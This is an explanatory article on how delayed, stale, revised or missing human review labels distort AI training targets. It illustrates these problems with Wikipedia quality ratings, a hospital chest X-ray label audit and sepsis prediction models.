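# Delayed human review labels as training targets for AI systems

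## What does a delayed review label record?

A review label is a recorded human verdict on an item, used as a training target for an AI system. For example, a moderator marks a comment as abusive, a bank's investigator marks a payment as fraudulent, or a paid rater scores a chatbot's answer, and a developer later trains a model on the results. The developer wants the model to predict or promote some property, called the target property, as it stands when the model is used. But the verdict applies only to the reviewed version, which is the state of the item that the reviewer saw. If a volunteer flags an encyclopedia page as badly sourced in March and another editor fixes the sources in April, the flag may still be in the training data in September.

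Most models of this kind come from supervised learning. An algorithm takes pairs of an item's description (its features) and its label, and fits a function that assigns labels, or label probabilities, to new items. The simplest theory assumes that the labels are honest, but Diochnos (2026) notes in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that they hardly ever are. Practitioners still tend to call them "ground truth". In *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) describe an internal hiring model that Amazon trained on its managers' past decisions and later scrapped. The model approximated those decisions, including their gender bias, even though its developers had left gender out of the features.

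Reinforcement learning does not need a correct answer for each item. A policy (the model seen as a rule for choosing actions or outputs) produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. For many tasks, such as writing a helpful answer, no program can compute the reward. Developers then collect human ratings or comparisons of outputs, fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an output, and use its predictions as the reward when training the policy. The reward model is trained by supervised learning, so any fault in the ratings passes through it to the policy. Raters usually judge an output as soon as they read it. Hindsight feedback is a judgement made after the output's consequences have appeared, in reality or in a simulation.

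### Five times

Behind each pair of features and label lie five dates, and few datasets keep all of them:

1. when software captured the features;
2. when the reviewed version existed;
3. when the reviewer gave the verdict;
4. when the verdict reached whoever trains the model;
5. when someone uses the trained model.

If the first two dates differ, the features describe one version of the item and the label describes another. The gap between the second and fifth dates is the time the item has had to change. Label delay is the time from the item's arrival to the arrival of its review label. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) calls it verification latency and writes it as V = T(y) − T(x), the label's time stamp minus the item's, with V infinite for a label that never comes. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*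 (2025) notes that the delay may be constant or random. The delay ends at the fourth date, so a short delay does not guarantee that the verdict is still current when the model runs. A label that arrived within a day can be three years old by then.

In software security, for example, the dates are hard to recover. Paramitha, Feng and Massacci (2025), in *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog*, rebuilt datasets of vulnerable code so that each label appears only from the day it became known. Their method requires the date when the code became available, the date of the label and the date from which an observer looks at the data. For the label date, they used the day the US National Vulnerability Database published the flaw. They had no dates for the code, so they assumed it existed before its label did. Ignoring these dates can cause label leakage, in which training or testing uses information about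 the label that nobody would have at the time of prediction.

### Four faults, none of them random noise

The textbook kind of bad label is random classification noise. For every item a coin with probability η, below one half, decides whether the label flips, regardless of what the item is or which class it belongs to. Suppose a model has a true error rate R. It disagrees with a noisy label either because the label is honest and the model wrong, with probability (1 − η)R, or because the label has flipped and the model is right, with probability η(1 − R). The sum is

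η + (1 − 2η)R.

With η at 10%, a model that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 14% of the labels, and one that is wrong 20% of the time disagrees with 26%, so the better model still has fewer disagreements. Diochnos calls this result central to the study of such noise, because it means that a developer can choose the model with the fewest disagreements and compensate for the noise with more data. In the classical theorem, the sufficient number of examples grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², where η now stands for the highest noise rate the developer allows for. At 40% that factor is 25, so the developer needs many more examples, but still a finite number.

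Delayed review produces four faults, and this remedy fits none of them.

In the mildest case, the label is correct but arrives late. In an example from *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026), a bank may wait weeks for confirmation of a fraudulent chargeback, so it lacks labels for its newest payments. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) describes a stream in which, at every step, annotators provide labels for the items from d steps earlier while the newest items arrive unlabeled. The delay matters little without drift, a change over time in the items or in the relation between their features and the target property. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that delay and drift do more damage together than their separate effects would suggest, since drift is most likely to go undetected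 during the wait. Extra labels from before the drift do not fix this problem.

A stale label was correct for the version that was reviewed but is no longer correct for the item. *Data quality dimensions for fair AI* (2023) notes that a label can become correct or incorrect over time, and proposes attaching a time frame to each label and estimating the probability of a change within it. That probability is unlikely to be the same for all items. People repair what reviewers flag, so "defective" labels tend to go out of date faster than "sound" ones. Older labels of either kind are less reliable than newer ones.

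A revised verdict is a new judgement of an unchanged item. Code that contains a vulnerability passes for sound until somebody discovers the flaw, and then the same code counts as vulnerable. Paramitha and colleagues build their method around labels of this sort. Fact-checking verdicts are also revised. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (2022) points to the controversy over a laboratory origin of COVID-19, in which factual assessments shifted dramatically over a short period. Errors in vulnerability labels tend to be false "sound" verdicts, because some flaws have not been found yet, and they cluster in recent code, where people have had the least time to look. If a record changes from "sound" to "vulnerable", readers can't tell from it whether the code or the opinion changed unless someone kept the reviewed version.

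Finally, some verdicts never arrive. Prati and de Faria observe that in credit underwriting, labels appear only for accepted applicants, so the model's own decisions hide everyone else's outcomes; medical screening can work the same way. Unlike random noise, which leaves every item with a label, missing verdicts remove a selected part of the sample. A developer who records the missing cases as "no problem" also adds labels that no reviewer gave. While an item is pending, meaning that no verdict has arrived yet, nobody can be sure whether its label is late or will never exist.

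### What the training loss estimates

Suppose now that labels have arrived and a developer trains on them in the usual way. Let Y be 1 if the record marks an item as defective and 0 if it does not, and let Z be 1 if the item really is defective. For an item with features x, the model gives a probability q that the label is 1. The usual penalty is log loss, also called cross-entropy: −log q when Y is 1, and −log(1 − q) when Y is 0. Write p for P(Y = 1 | x), the share of items with these features that carry the label "defective". The average penalty is then

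−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

and its slope in q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the penalty has a single lowest point, at q = p. Z does not occur anywhere in the calculation. A model that minimises log loss estimates the probability that a reviewer's record reads "defective", and it estimates the probability of a defect only to the extent that the two agree.

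*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2021) explains that the same holds for every strictly proper loss, meaning any loss that is minimized on average only by predicting the label's true probability. The paper also covers simple noise, where a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the wrong classes. With two classes and a flip rate of 20%, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74. The more probable class remains the more probable one, so accuracy holds up. In a small experiment with that flip rate, a network trained on noisy labels reached 98.4% accuracy on clean test data, against 99.2% for one trained on clean labels. However, its probabilities drifted toward the middle and no longer matched the frequencies of the true classes, a failure known as miscalibration.

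Other kinds of noise can change the more probable class itself. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) divide inputs into those where the best guess about the label is also the best guess about the truth, and those where it is not. On the second group, a model that fits the labels perfectly gives the wrong answer, and more labels only increase its confidence in that answer. Their experiments also suggest a limit to the derivation above, which describes a flexible model with unlimited data. When they gave a standard correction method the exact flip probabilities, which no practitioner has, test accuracy on image collections rose at first, then fell to the level of training without correction. The networks had begun to memorise individual labels. So a large network trained for long enough on a finite set may reproduce single verdicts, including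 errors, rather than their average.

For review labels it helps to break the gap between record and reality into two parts. At features x,

P(Y | x) − P(Z at use | x) = [P(Y | x) − P(Z at review | x)] + [P(Z at review | x) − P(Z at use | x)].

The first bracket is the reviewer's error and the second is the change since the review. Most of the literature on bad targets is about the reviewer's error. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the unobserved outcome that people care about from the proxy target, the recorded quantity on which developers train a model instead. For instance, the cost of a patient's care may stand in for medical need. The reviewer's error can also change over the years. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) uses the term annotation drift for shifts in labelling that occur when team members leave or procedures change,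 while the items stay the same.

The brackets need separate attention because their errors can cancel. Suppose, for example, that reviewers flagged 30% of the items with certain features, that 25% were defective at the time, and that 10% are defective now. The model's estimate is 20 points too high, with 5 points due to the reviewers and 15 to later repairs. If the reviewers had been lax and flagged only 10%, the brackets would be −15 and +15, and the model would look perfectly calibrated until the reviewers improved or the repairs stopped. The training data can't reveal this problem, because they contain Y and neither value of Z. A fresh re-review, meaning a new human judgement of an item's present version made to check an old label, can measure the total gap. Dividing that gap between the brackets also requires a second, more careful review of the old version.

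### An invented example with 10,000 pages

Suppose reviewers labelled 1,000 of 10,000 web pages as defective and made no mistakes, so the first bracket is zero. Since then, editors have repaired 60% of the 1,000, and 2% of the other 9,000 have become defective. A model reproduces every label using features that date from the time of the review and so don't reflect the later edits.

| | Defective now | Sound now | Total |
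|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled defective | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Labelled sound | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 580 | 9,420 | 10,000 |

The model matches the old labels perfectly. Against the pages as they are now, its precision (the share of flagged pages that are defective) is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%, and its recall (the share of defective pages that it flags) is 400 out of 580, or 69%. Its accuracy (the share of all pages it gets right) is 92.2%, lower than the 94.2% achieved by a rule that flags no pages.

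That rule finds no defects and nobody would want it, so the result partly reflects the limits of accuracy as a measure. Prati and de Faria stress that accuracy and precision both depend on how common each class is, and here most pages are sound. But the comparison also shows how much staleness differs from random noise. The model beats the all-sound rule by 100% to 90% on the old labels but loses to it on the present pages. If each label were flipped independently with the same probability below one half, the expected ranking of two models fixed in advance would not change. Staleness reverses the ranking here with only 780 wrong labels in 10,000, because 600 of them are on pages that reviewers had flagged. The probability of a defect among those pages has dropped from 1 to 0.4, so "sound" is now the better guess. They are now among the inputs on which Feng and colleagues would expect a faithful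 model to fail.

The change in the overall defect rate understates how many labels are now wrong. The share of defective pages fell from 10% to 5.8%, a drop of 4.2 points, but 7.8% of the labels are wrong, because repairs and new defects partly cancel in the total. A larger review would not have helped, since a million pages judged on the same day, with the same rates of repair and decay, would give the same percentages. The old labels are still useful for sorting pages. A flagged page is twenty times as likely to be defective today as an unflagged one (40% against 2%), and an editor who checked only the flagged tenth of the collection would find more than two thirds of the pages that are now defective.

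## What happens when an item changes after it was reviewed?

The model in the invented example read each page as it stood on the day of the review, so it could not detect later repairs. A model that reads the current text could detect them if it had been trained on the right examples. Suppose a volunteer marks an article with two references as badly sourced, and editors then add forty more. If a developer pairs the old verdict with today's text, a well-sourced article gets the label "badly sourced", and a model trained on many such pairs will learn little about sourcing. It is better to train the model on the verdict and the version that was reviewed, then run it on the current version. Researchers have done this for Wikipedia, which keeps most past versions of its articles. An audit of hospital X-rays shows what can go wrong when a dataset's makers skip this step.

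### How Wikipedia's ratings fall behind

Volunteers on the English Wikipedia rate articles in seven classes, which from lowest to highest are Stub, Start, C, B, Good Article, A and Featured Article. WikiProjects, which are groups of editors who share an interest such as military history, do much of the rating. *Automatic Quality Assessment of Wikipedia Articles* (Moás and Lopes, 2023) reports that Stubs and Starts make up more than 80% of the English articles and that some articles have no rating. Volunteers choose when to rate, and *Interpolating Quality Dynamics in Wikipedia and Demonstrating the Keilana Effect* (Halfaker, 2017) describes their assessments as "sporadic and unpredictable".

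Das, Guda and colleagues, in *Quality change*, traced the ratings of 30,826 articles up to June 2019. About 52% had been evaluated only once. The sample makes re-rating look more common than it is, because it has similar numbers of articles from most classes, while most of the encyclopedia consists of Stub and Start articles. In the paper's merged Stub and Start class, 10,647 of 10,780 articles had never changed class.

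An old rating can still be accurate. A two-sentence article about a village may have been rated a Stub ten years ago and still be one. When volunteers upgraded an article from Stub or Start to C or B, they did so an average of 1,254 days after the earlier rating. That figure is only an upper limit on the average time the old rating was out of date, because an article may have deserved its new class for three years or for three days before the upgrade. To find out how many ratings are out of date now, somebody has to review the current articles again.

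The lag is easier to see after a burst of editing. In *The Success and Failure of Quality Improvement Projects in Peer Production Communities* (2015), Warncke-Wang, Ayukaev and colleagues studied several projects to improve Wikipedia articles. In one, the Collaboration of the Week, members of a WikiProject work on an article together for a week or two. Among 518 of these articles that volunteers later rated again, the median wait for the new rating was 157.6 days, and most had changed again by then. Only 57 were rated within ten edits and with less than 100 bytes of change. In the WikiCup, a contest in which editors earn points for steps such as getting an article through formal review, 1,073 of 1,617 articles met the same conditions, probably because contestants needed the verdict to score.

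Most recorded changes to Wikipedia article ratings are upward. In the sample of Das and colleagues, 13,249 articles had only ever moved up and 221 had only ever moved down. This suggests that a stale rating on Wikipedia is usually too low. The records may exaggerate the pattern, because an editor who has improved an article has a reason to ask for a new rating, while nobody has a similar reason to report that an article has got worse.

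### Pairing each rating with its revision

Warncke-Wang and colleagues wanted to know how good each article was on the day a project ended, but the volunteers' ratings came too late, so the researchers trained a model to estimate the class of any version. They collected 29,828 rated articles, with about 5,000 from most classes, and searched each article's rating history for when it first entered its class. They retrieved the text from that moment and computed eleven features, including its length, its numbers of references and links, and whether it had an infobox (a summary panel). After dropping the rare A class, they fitted a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. On articles held back for testing, the model predicted the right class 59% of the time and came within one class 89.5% of the time.

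TeBlunthuis (2021), in *Measuring Wikipedia Article Quality in One Dimension by Extending ORES*, credits this approach to Warncke-Wang and colleagues and its further development to Halfaker. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, ran such a model in its Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES). A researcher can use this kind of model to score the current version of an article that reviewers last rated in 2012, or every version in between.

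Pairing handles a change made after the review only if the features reflect it. The eleven features count references and headings but do not measure factual accuracy. If an editor replaces a true sentence with a false one of the same length, the model will give the new version the same class as the old one. The features work better for changes in length, sourcing and layout, which account for much of the difference between a Stub and a Good Article.

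Halfaker also combined the model's six class probabilities into a single score to track gradual change between ratings. The score is an average of the class numbers, from 0 for a Stub and 1 for a Start up to 5 for a Featured Article, weighted by their probabilities. An article equally likely to be C or B scores 2.5. This method assumes that the classes are evenly spaced, but TeBlunthuis found that they are not. On one version of his own scale, Stubs take up 28% of the range and C-class articles only 4%. The two kinds of score still correlate at about 0.98, so assuming even spacing has little effect on studies of broad trends, but it can distort estimates of how far a mid-range article has moved since its review.

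### Are new ratings accurate when made?

A label can be wrong even if the item has not changed since the review, because reviewers make mistakes. Data from Warncke-Wang and colleagues give some reason to doubt TeBlunthuis's statement that it "seems safe to assume" that new assessments are accurate when volunteers make them. Warncke-Wang and colleagues compared their model with 257 new ratings of articles that students had worked on for university courses. They kept only ratings made soon after the students' last edits, so that staleness could not explain a disagreement. In 64 of the cases where the model and the volunteers disagreed, the volunteers had chosen Start, a rating whose criteria describe an article that "lacks adequate reliable sources". An experienced Wikipedian inspected a random 23 of these articles, and 20 seemed to have several or many reliable sources.

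Those 23 articles came from the model's apparent errors, so the rate of 20 out of 23 doesn't apply to ratings in general. For the student articles, a rough lower estimate is that about 56 of the 257 new ratings, or 22%, were too low, assuming the 23 are typical of the 64. This leaves out any mistakes that the model shared with the volunteers. An error rate of 22% is large enough to matter, but the estimate rests on one expert's opinion about one criterion and may not hold for articles that went through formal review.

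Volunteers also appear to disagree with one another about ratings. Das and colleagues found 1,286 articles whose rating left a class and later returned to it. In 180 of them, at least one round trip took less than 15 days, and they suspect conflicts between editors. Some of these articles may have improved and then worsened within two weeks, but in many cases opinions of the text probably changed more than the text itself. The 180 articles are only 0.6% of the sample, but most articles have a single rating, so this count can't show whether editors would disagree about them.

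The student articles also show that a model can be right where its labels are wrong. A model fitted to thousands of ratings estimates how volunteers usually rate articles with similar features, so it can reveal one volunteer's mistake. But if most volunteers underrated student work in the same way, the model would learn to underrate it too.

### Recalibrating ORES

The ORES model had another fault, which came from how its developers chose the training data. They used equal numbers of articles from each class, as Warncke-Wang and colleagues had tried to do, because a random sample would contain almost nothing but Stubs and Starts. As a result, the model's predictions start from the assumption that Featured Articles are as common as Stubs, but TeBlunthuis's data contain 3,359,351 Stubs and 7,438 Featured Articles.

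TeBlunthuis corrected this by fitting a second model on top of the ORES probabilities. The second model, an ordinal regression, gives each article a quality score φ and each class k a threshold α(k), such that

log [P(class ≤ k) / P(class > k)] = α(k) − φ.

An article whose score equals the threshold for class k has an even chance of belonging to that class or a lower one, and a higher score makes a higher class more likely. When fitting the model, TeBlunthuis weighted each example by its class's share of the population divided by that class's share of the sample. Stubs are 70% of rated articles and 17% of his sample, so each stub gets a weight of 4.23, while each Featured Article gets 0.01. He also computed weights for a random sample of revisions, because good articles have far more revisions than poor ones.

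| Population used for scoring | ORES's most probable class | Model weighted for that population |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each class | 55% correct | 52% correct |
| Random revisions | 58% correct | 61% correct |
| Random articles | 65% correct | 76% correct |

The gain in accuracy is large for random articles, but accuracy again overstates how well the model performs. Labelling every article a Stub would be right 70% of the time, which is more often than ORES and not much less often than the reweighted model. The reweighted model's accuracy is also partly due to almost never predicting C, a class that has few articles and is hard to tell from its neighbours. The model would therefore be poor at finding C-class articles that deserve promotion.

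Reweighting does not update any labels, and the weights themselves are based on class totals of recorded ratings, which lag behind the edits. If a tenth of the recorded Stubs have since grown into Starts, the weight for Stubs is too high, and the corrected model will predict "Stub" too often for the articles that have changed.

TeBlunthuis also found that ORES did worse on newer data. Its reported accuracy to within one quality class was 90%, but it was 86% on his balanced sample, taken from a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia. His comparison does not isolate the cause. Editors may have started writing articles differently, raters may have changed what they expect of a B-class article, or the two test samples may differ. Pairing ratings with revisions would not have prevented any of this, because a model trained on correctly paired examples from earlier years still reflects the articles and standards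 of those years.

### One admission's diagnoses on every X-ray

In *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray*, Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) audited 29,083 chest radiographs from 10,479 patients, one for each hospital admission. Each image has a yes-or-no label for each of eight conditions, including pneumonia, fracture and scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine). The labels come from the diagnosis codes the hospital recorded for that admission, so the "reviewed version" is the patient during that stay.

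Each patient's labels were the same on every radiograph, even those taken years apart. A search through the diagnosis codes for all 75,339 of these patients' admissions found a rule that exactly reproduced the labels for 10,477 patients. The rule takes the admission that comes last in the data file, which is not necessarily the latest by date, searches the titles of its diagnosis codes for keywords, and copies the result to all of that patient's radiographs.

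Only 36.0% of the radiographs therefore had labels from their own admission. Another 31.9% had labels from an earlier admission and 32.0% from a later one. Applying the same keyword rule to each radiograph's own admission changed at least one label for 10,707 images, or 36.8% of the total. Nearly all of these must be among the 18,604 images with labels from another admission, so more than half of those images had at least one wrong label out of eight. Labels from earlier admissions are out of date, and labels from later ones can include a disease that began after the image was taken.

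Bui and colleagues argue that the damage depends on the condition. Pneumonia clears up and a broken rib heals, so a diagnosis from one stay is weak evidence about an X-ray from a stay two years later. Scoliosis persists, so a label for it taken from another stay is usually still correct. They also tested how well old diagnoses predict new ones, using a rule that predicts a condition whenever the hospital had coded it in any earlier admission. They scored the rule by F2, which combines precision P and recall R as 5PR/(4P + R) and weights recall more heavily. The table compares this score with the score for calling every image positive. The last column's figures for arthritis and lung cancer follow from how common the labels are.

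| Condition | Copied positives with no such code in the image's own admission | F2, "coded before" | F2, "always positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 33.4% | 0.272 | 0.690 |
| Arthritis | 33.2% | 0.525 | 0.176 |
| Scoliosis | 48.0% | 0.385 | 0.022 |
| Lung cancer | 13.1% | 0.741 | 0.647 |

The F2 columns fit the argument. Past arthritis or scoliosis predicts a present code well, while past pneumonia predicts one poorly, although pneumonia also starts from a high "always positive" score because it is so common. The first column does not fit. If scoliosis persists, most of its copied positives should remain when checked against the image's own admission, but 48% of them disappear.

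The most likely explanation is that patients still had the disease but hospital staff did not code it again. Staff code what matters for a particular stay, and scoliosis may not matter when someone comes in with a heart attack. Bui and colleagues treat a missing code as a negative label, and they cite earlier work which found that hospitals under-record common codes by up to 35% in a related database. The scoliosis figure is also imprecise because the original labels include only 45 positive patients. For a chronic condition, strict matching can therefore replace a true borrowed label with a false negative. It would make more sense to carry chronic diagnoses forward to later admissions and use strict matching only for acute ones.

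### Which fault caused which result?

Before the audit, Bui and colleagues had used the same data to compare ways of training models on rare conditions. A model that saw only eleven items from the patient's health record, such as age, heart rate and smoking, beat every model that saw the X-ray. Two faults together produced this result. The first test had split the data by radiograph, so most test patients also appeared in the training data. The dataset also gave all of a patient's images the same eleven values and the same labels, so the values identified the patient. A lookup table that copied the label from a training image with identical values scored an F2 of 0.788, against 0.791 for the trained models.

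The researchers varied the split and the labels independently to separate the faults. The figures below are the health-record model's F2 minus the F2 of calling every image positive.

| | Patients shared between training and test | Patients kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Labels copied across admissions | +0.509 | −0.002 |
| Labels from the image's own admission | +0.131 | +0.004 |

Keeping training and test patients separate removes the whole advantage, whichever labels are used. Correcting the labels while patients still overlap removes about three quarters of it. The remaining 0.131 comes from recognising patients whose condition persisted. The overlap therefore let the model score better by recognising patients, and the copied labels made this far more effective because a patient's label never changed. A second set of labels, which software had extracted from the radiologist's report on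 each image, is consistent with this. With those labels, sharing patients raised the health-record model's F2 by only 0.021. However, the two sets of labels cover different findings, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of copying.

The overlap also explains why complicated models had looked best. Large tree models can memorise exact combinations of values, and they performed much better than the others while patients overlapped. Once the patients were separated, plain logistic regression performed slightly better on the health-record data.

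Matching dates does not correct the keyword errors, because those labels were wrong even for their own admission. The search for "fracture" most often matched the title "age-related osteoporosis without current pathological fracture". Only 11.1% of patients labelled with tuberculosis had a code for the disease, while the rest had codes for things like a skin-test reaction or a past history. The "lung cancer" label covered malignant tumours anywhere in the body. The staff had entered the codes correctly, and the errors came from the keyword rule.

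This third fault explains much of why the X-rays had seemed uninformative. With patients kept apart and labels realigned, the best image model distinguished "lung cancer" images from the others with an AUROC of 0.650. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.) Restricting the label to cancers that start in the lung or its airways raised the figure to 0.818. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the narrower label is a different and rarer target, and the model's earlier training had included 96.6% of the radiographs, without labels. Still, the improvement is unsurprising, because a chest X-ray reveals lung cancer better than it reveals cancer in general.

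Realigning the labels helped little on its own. With the data split by patient, the image model's margin over a baseline that always predicts "positive" rose from 0.014 to 0.025. Using old diagnoses as inputs helped much more. A model given only the patient's age and which of the eight conditions the hospital had coded in earlier admissions reached an F2 of 0.439, compared with 0.294 for the model given the original health-record values. An outdated label can be a useful input even if it is a bad target, provided the input also indicates that the label is old.

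### What matching cannot repair

A label can be matched to the version that was reviewed only if that version still exists, but some old versions are no longer available. Wikipedia's administrators delete some revisions, for example over copyright. In those cases, Warncke-Wang and colleagues used the next available revision, which may well be the one from which somebody had just cut the offending text. TeBlunthuis excluded such cases. This removed only 80 of 30,000, but 31 of those were Stubs and one was a Good Article, so the losses were not random. A developer may have no old version to match on sites that keep no history, or that keep a fact-checking note's ratings after its author has rewritten it.

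A version can also cover too long a period. A hospital stay may last weeks, and Bui and colleagues point out that a condition coded for the stay may not be visible on the X-ray, or even have been present when the technician took it. The dataset's laboratory values, which are used as inputs, have the same problem. The code that assembled them took the first result from an unsorted list, with no time limit, so some may date from after the X-ray. Bui and colleagues realigned the diagnoses but did not change these values.

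Changed standards are harder to deal with, because the collection can be misleading even when every pair is correct. Suppose Wikipedians once gave a B to an article with ten references and now give it a C. Each rating matches its revision and was fair by the rules of its day. A model trained on both periods will predict a mixture of B and C, which matches neither period's standard. Training only on recent ratings avoids the mixture but leaves fewer examples, and they come from whichever articles volunteers happened to rate recently. One could check whether standards have changed by asking current raters to judge some archived revisions without telling them the original class.

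A gradual change in how the hospital assigns its codes would be hard to find in the radiograph data, because the hospital database shifts each patient's dates by a different amount to protect privacy. This keeps each patient's admissions in order, which is enough to match labels to stays, but it hides the real calendar year, which Bui and colleagues could only estimate from three-year bands.

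## Does the model predict the condition or the reviewer's reaction to it?

When hospital staff left scoliosis out of a patient's codes, the label depended on what they were treating as well as on whether the patient had scoliosis. Sepsis labels depend on staff even more, because the usual definitions count a past patient as septic only if a clinician ordered the tests and drugs used for a suspected infection. These labels are a proxy for sepsis, so a model trained on them can score well by predicting what clinicians will do or by repeating what they have just done.

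Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. No single test confirms it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Many hospitals therefore run software that scores every patient several times an hour and alerts staff when a score passes a threshold. Epic, which sells health-record software, makes two widely used versions of such a model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 still used the first.

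### A label that needs an order

Researchers usually label past patients by applying a rule to their records, most often Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition with two parts. In the version that Wong and colleagues used, the patient must first have a suspected infection, meaning that a clinician ordered a culture of a body fluid and the patient received at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it. The patient's SOFA score, which grades how badly organs such as the lungs and kidneys are failing, must also have risen by at least two points at around the same time.

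The first part records a clinician's suspicion. This is especially clear in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026), which had no culture results for its Berlin patients and so inferred an infection whenever staff gave antibiotics at least daily for three days. Under either version, an infected patient with failing organs gets the label "no sepsis" if nobody treats them. A patient whose kidneys fail for another reason can get the label "sepsis" if staff take cultures and give antibiotics as a precaution.

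As before, let Y be the label and Z the truth. For patients with features x,

P(Y = 1 | x) = s(x) P(Z = 1 | x) + f(x) P(Z = 0 | x),

where s(x) is the share of septic patients whom the rule labels as septic, and f(x) is the share of other patients whom it labels as septic by mistake. A model that minimises log loss estimates the left-hand side. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients have sepsis both among those with a fever and among frail patients without one. Staff treat 18 of the 20 feverish patients and only 8 of the 20 frail ones, and the rule makes no other errors. A model that fits the labels perfectly will put the risk at 18% for the first group and 8% for the second. If the hospital sends alerts above 10%, the model will miss every frail patient, just where clinicians already miss the most. A better model that gave both groups 20% would look worse on paper, because the record counts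 12 of the 20 septic frail patients as false alarms.

### How an order turns into a warning

The equation describes a model that forecasts the clinician's verdict, but a model can also repeat a verdict the clinician has already reached. In an invented example, a patient arrives at an emergency department at 2:00 with a fever.

1. At 2:15 the model reads the temperature and heart rate and gives a low score.
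2. At 3:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and a lactate test, which helps to show how serious an infection has become.
3. At 3:15 the model reads a record that now contains these orders. In the training data, patients with such orders received the label "sepsis" far more often than others, so the score rises.
4. At 3:45 the doctor orders antibiotics, and at 4:00 the score passes the threshold and an alert appears.
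5. At 6:00 a laboratory result shows that the kidneys are failing. The SOFA score has now risen by two points, so a researcher later records 6:00 as the onset of sepsis.

The alert counts as correct and two hours early, but it reached the doctor an hour after she suspected sepsis herself. The model used only information that was in the record at 4:00. Whether this is label leakage depends on when the hospital needs the prediction. If it wants a warning before staff suspect sepsis, the model would not have the orders at that point.

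The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) cites this as an example of treatment information that leaks the presence of a condition into training data. Removing antibiotics from the inputs would still leave signs that clinicians suspected the condition. A lactate value exists only because somebody ordered the test, and even a missing value can be informative. Do and colleagues gave their model an indicator of whether each input was missing, and note that such indicators capture testing behaviour and may encode one hospital's habits.

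Moving the label earlier doesn't solve the problem either. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (2026) uses a public dataset in which the positive label starts six hours before the recorded onset. But in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, a University of Michigan study by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), a quarter of the antibiotic orders for septic patients came more than 11 hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria. If the dataset's hospitals worked similarly, many of its early labels also start after a clinician acted.

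### Did the first Epic model repeat clinicians' suspicions?

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 adult encounters at two emergency departments in Houston in 2023. They defined the onset of sepsis as the rise in the SOFA score. The first Epic model had a recall (sensitivity) of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert.

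That percentage is the 550 encounters in which sepsis followed an alert within six hours, divided by the sum of those 550 and the 3,180 septic encounters with no alert. Another 1,703 septic patients had an alert at some other time, and the calculation counts them as "not sepsis". Counting them as misses gives 550 out of 5,433, or 10.1%. Counting every alert, including those after onset, gives 41.5%. The paper also states that 1,126 alerts came in the six hours before sepsis, about twice the 550, and does not explain the difference. The model missed most cases by any of these counts.

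Half of the alerts for septic patients came after the recorded onset, so the median lead time was zero minutes. This doesn't explain why the alerts were late, because a model that reads only vital signs can be late too. Ostermayer and colleagues suspect both that orders raised the scores and that the alerts, which were live throughout, led staff to place orders. Their study design can't separate the two effects.

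Kamran and colleagues ran a more direct test on 77,582 inpatient stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis under a combination of two official definitions. In 84.8% of the septic stays, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the criteria. The researchers evaluated the same model three times, cutting off its predictions at an earlier point each time. For each stay they kept the highest score before the cut-off, so the AUROC compares the peak scores of stays with and without sepsis.

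| Predictions counted | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first order, whichever came first | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The precision in the last row is about the same as the share of all stays with sepsis, 4.9%, so an alert at that stage did not help predict who would develop it. In *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, a University of Michigan news story about the study, Smith suggested that the model may be "cribbing doctors' suspicions".

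But prediction is also harder earlier in a stay, when the record contains less. Septic patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the time of the first relevant order, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 on the earlier task. If that nine-point drop measures how much harder the earlier task is, the orders can account for only about six of the fifteen points the Epic model lost. This split is rough, since a nursing score can also reflect a nurse's worry.

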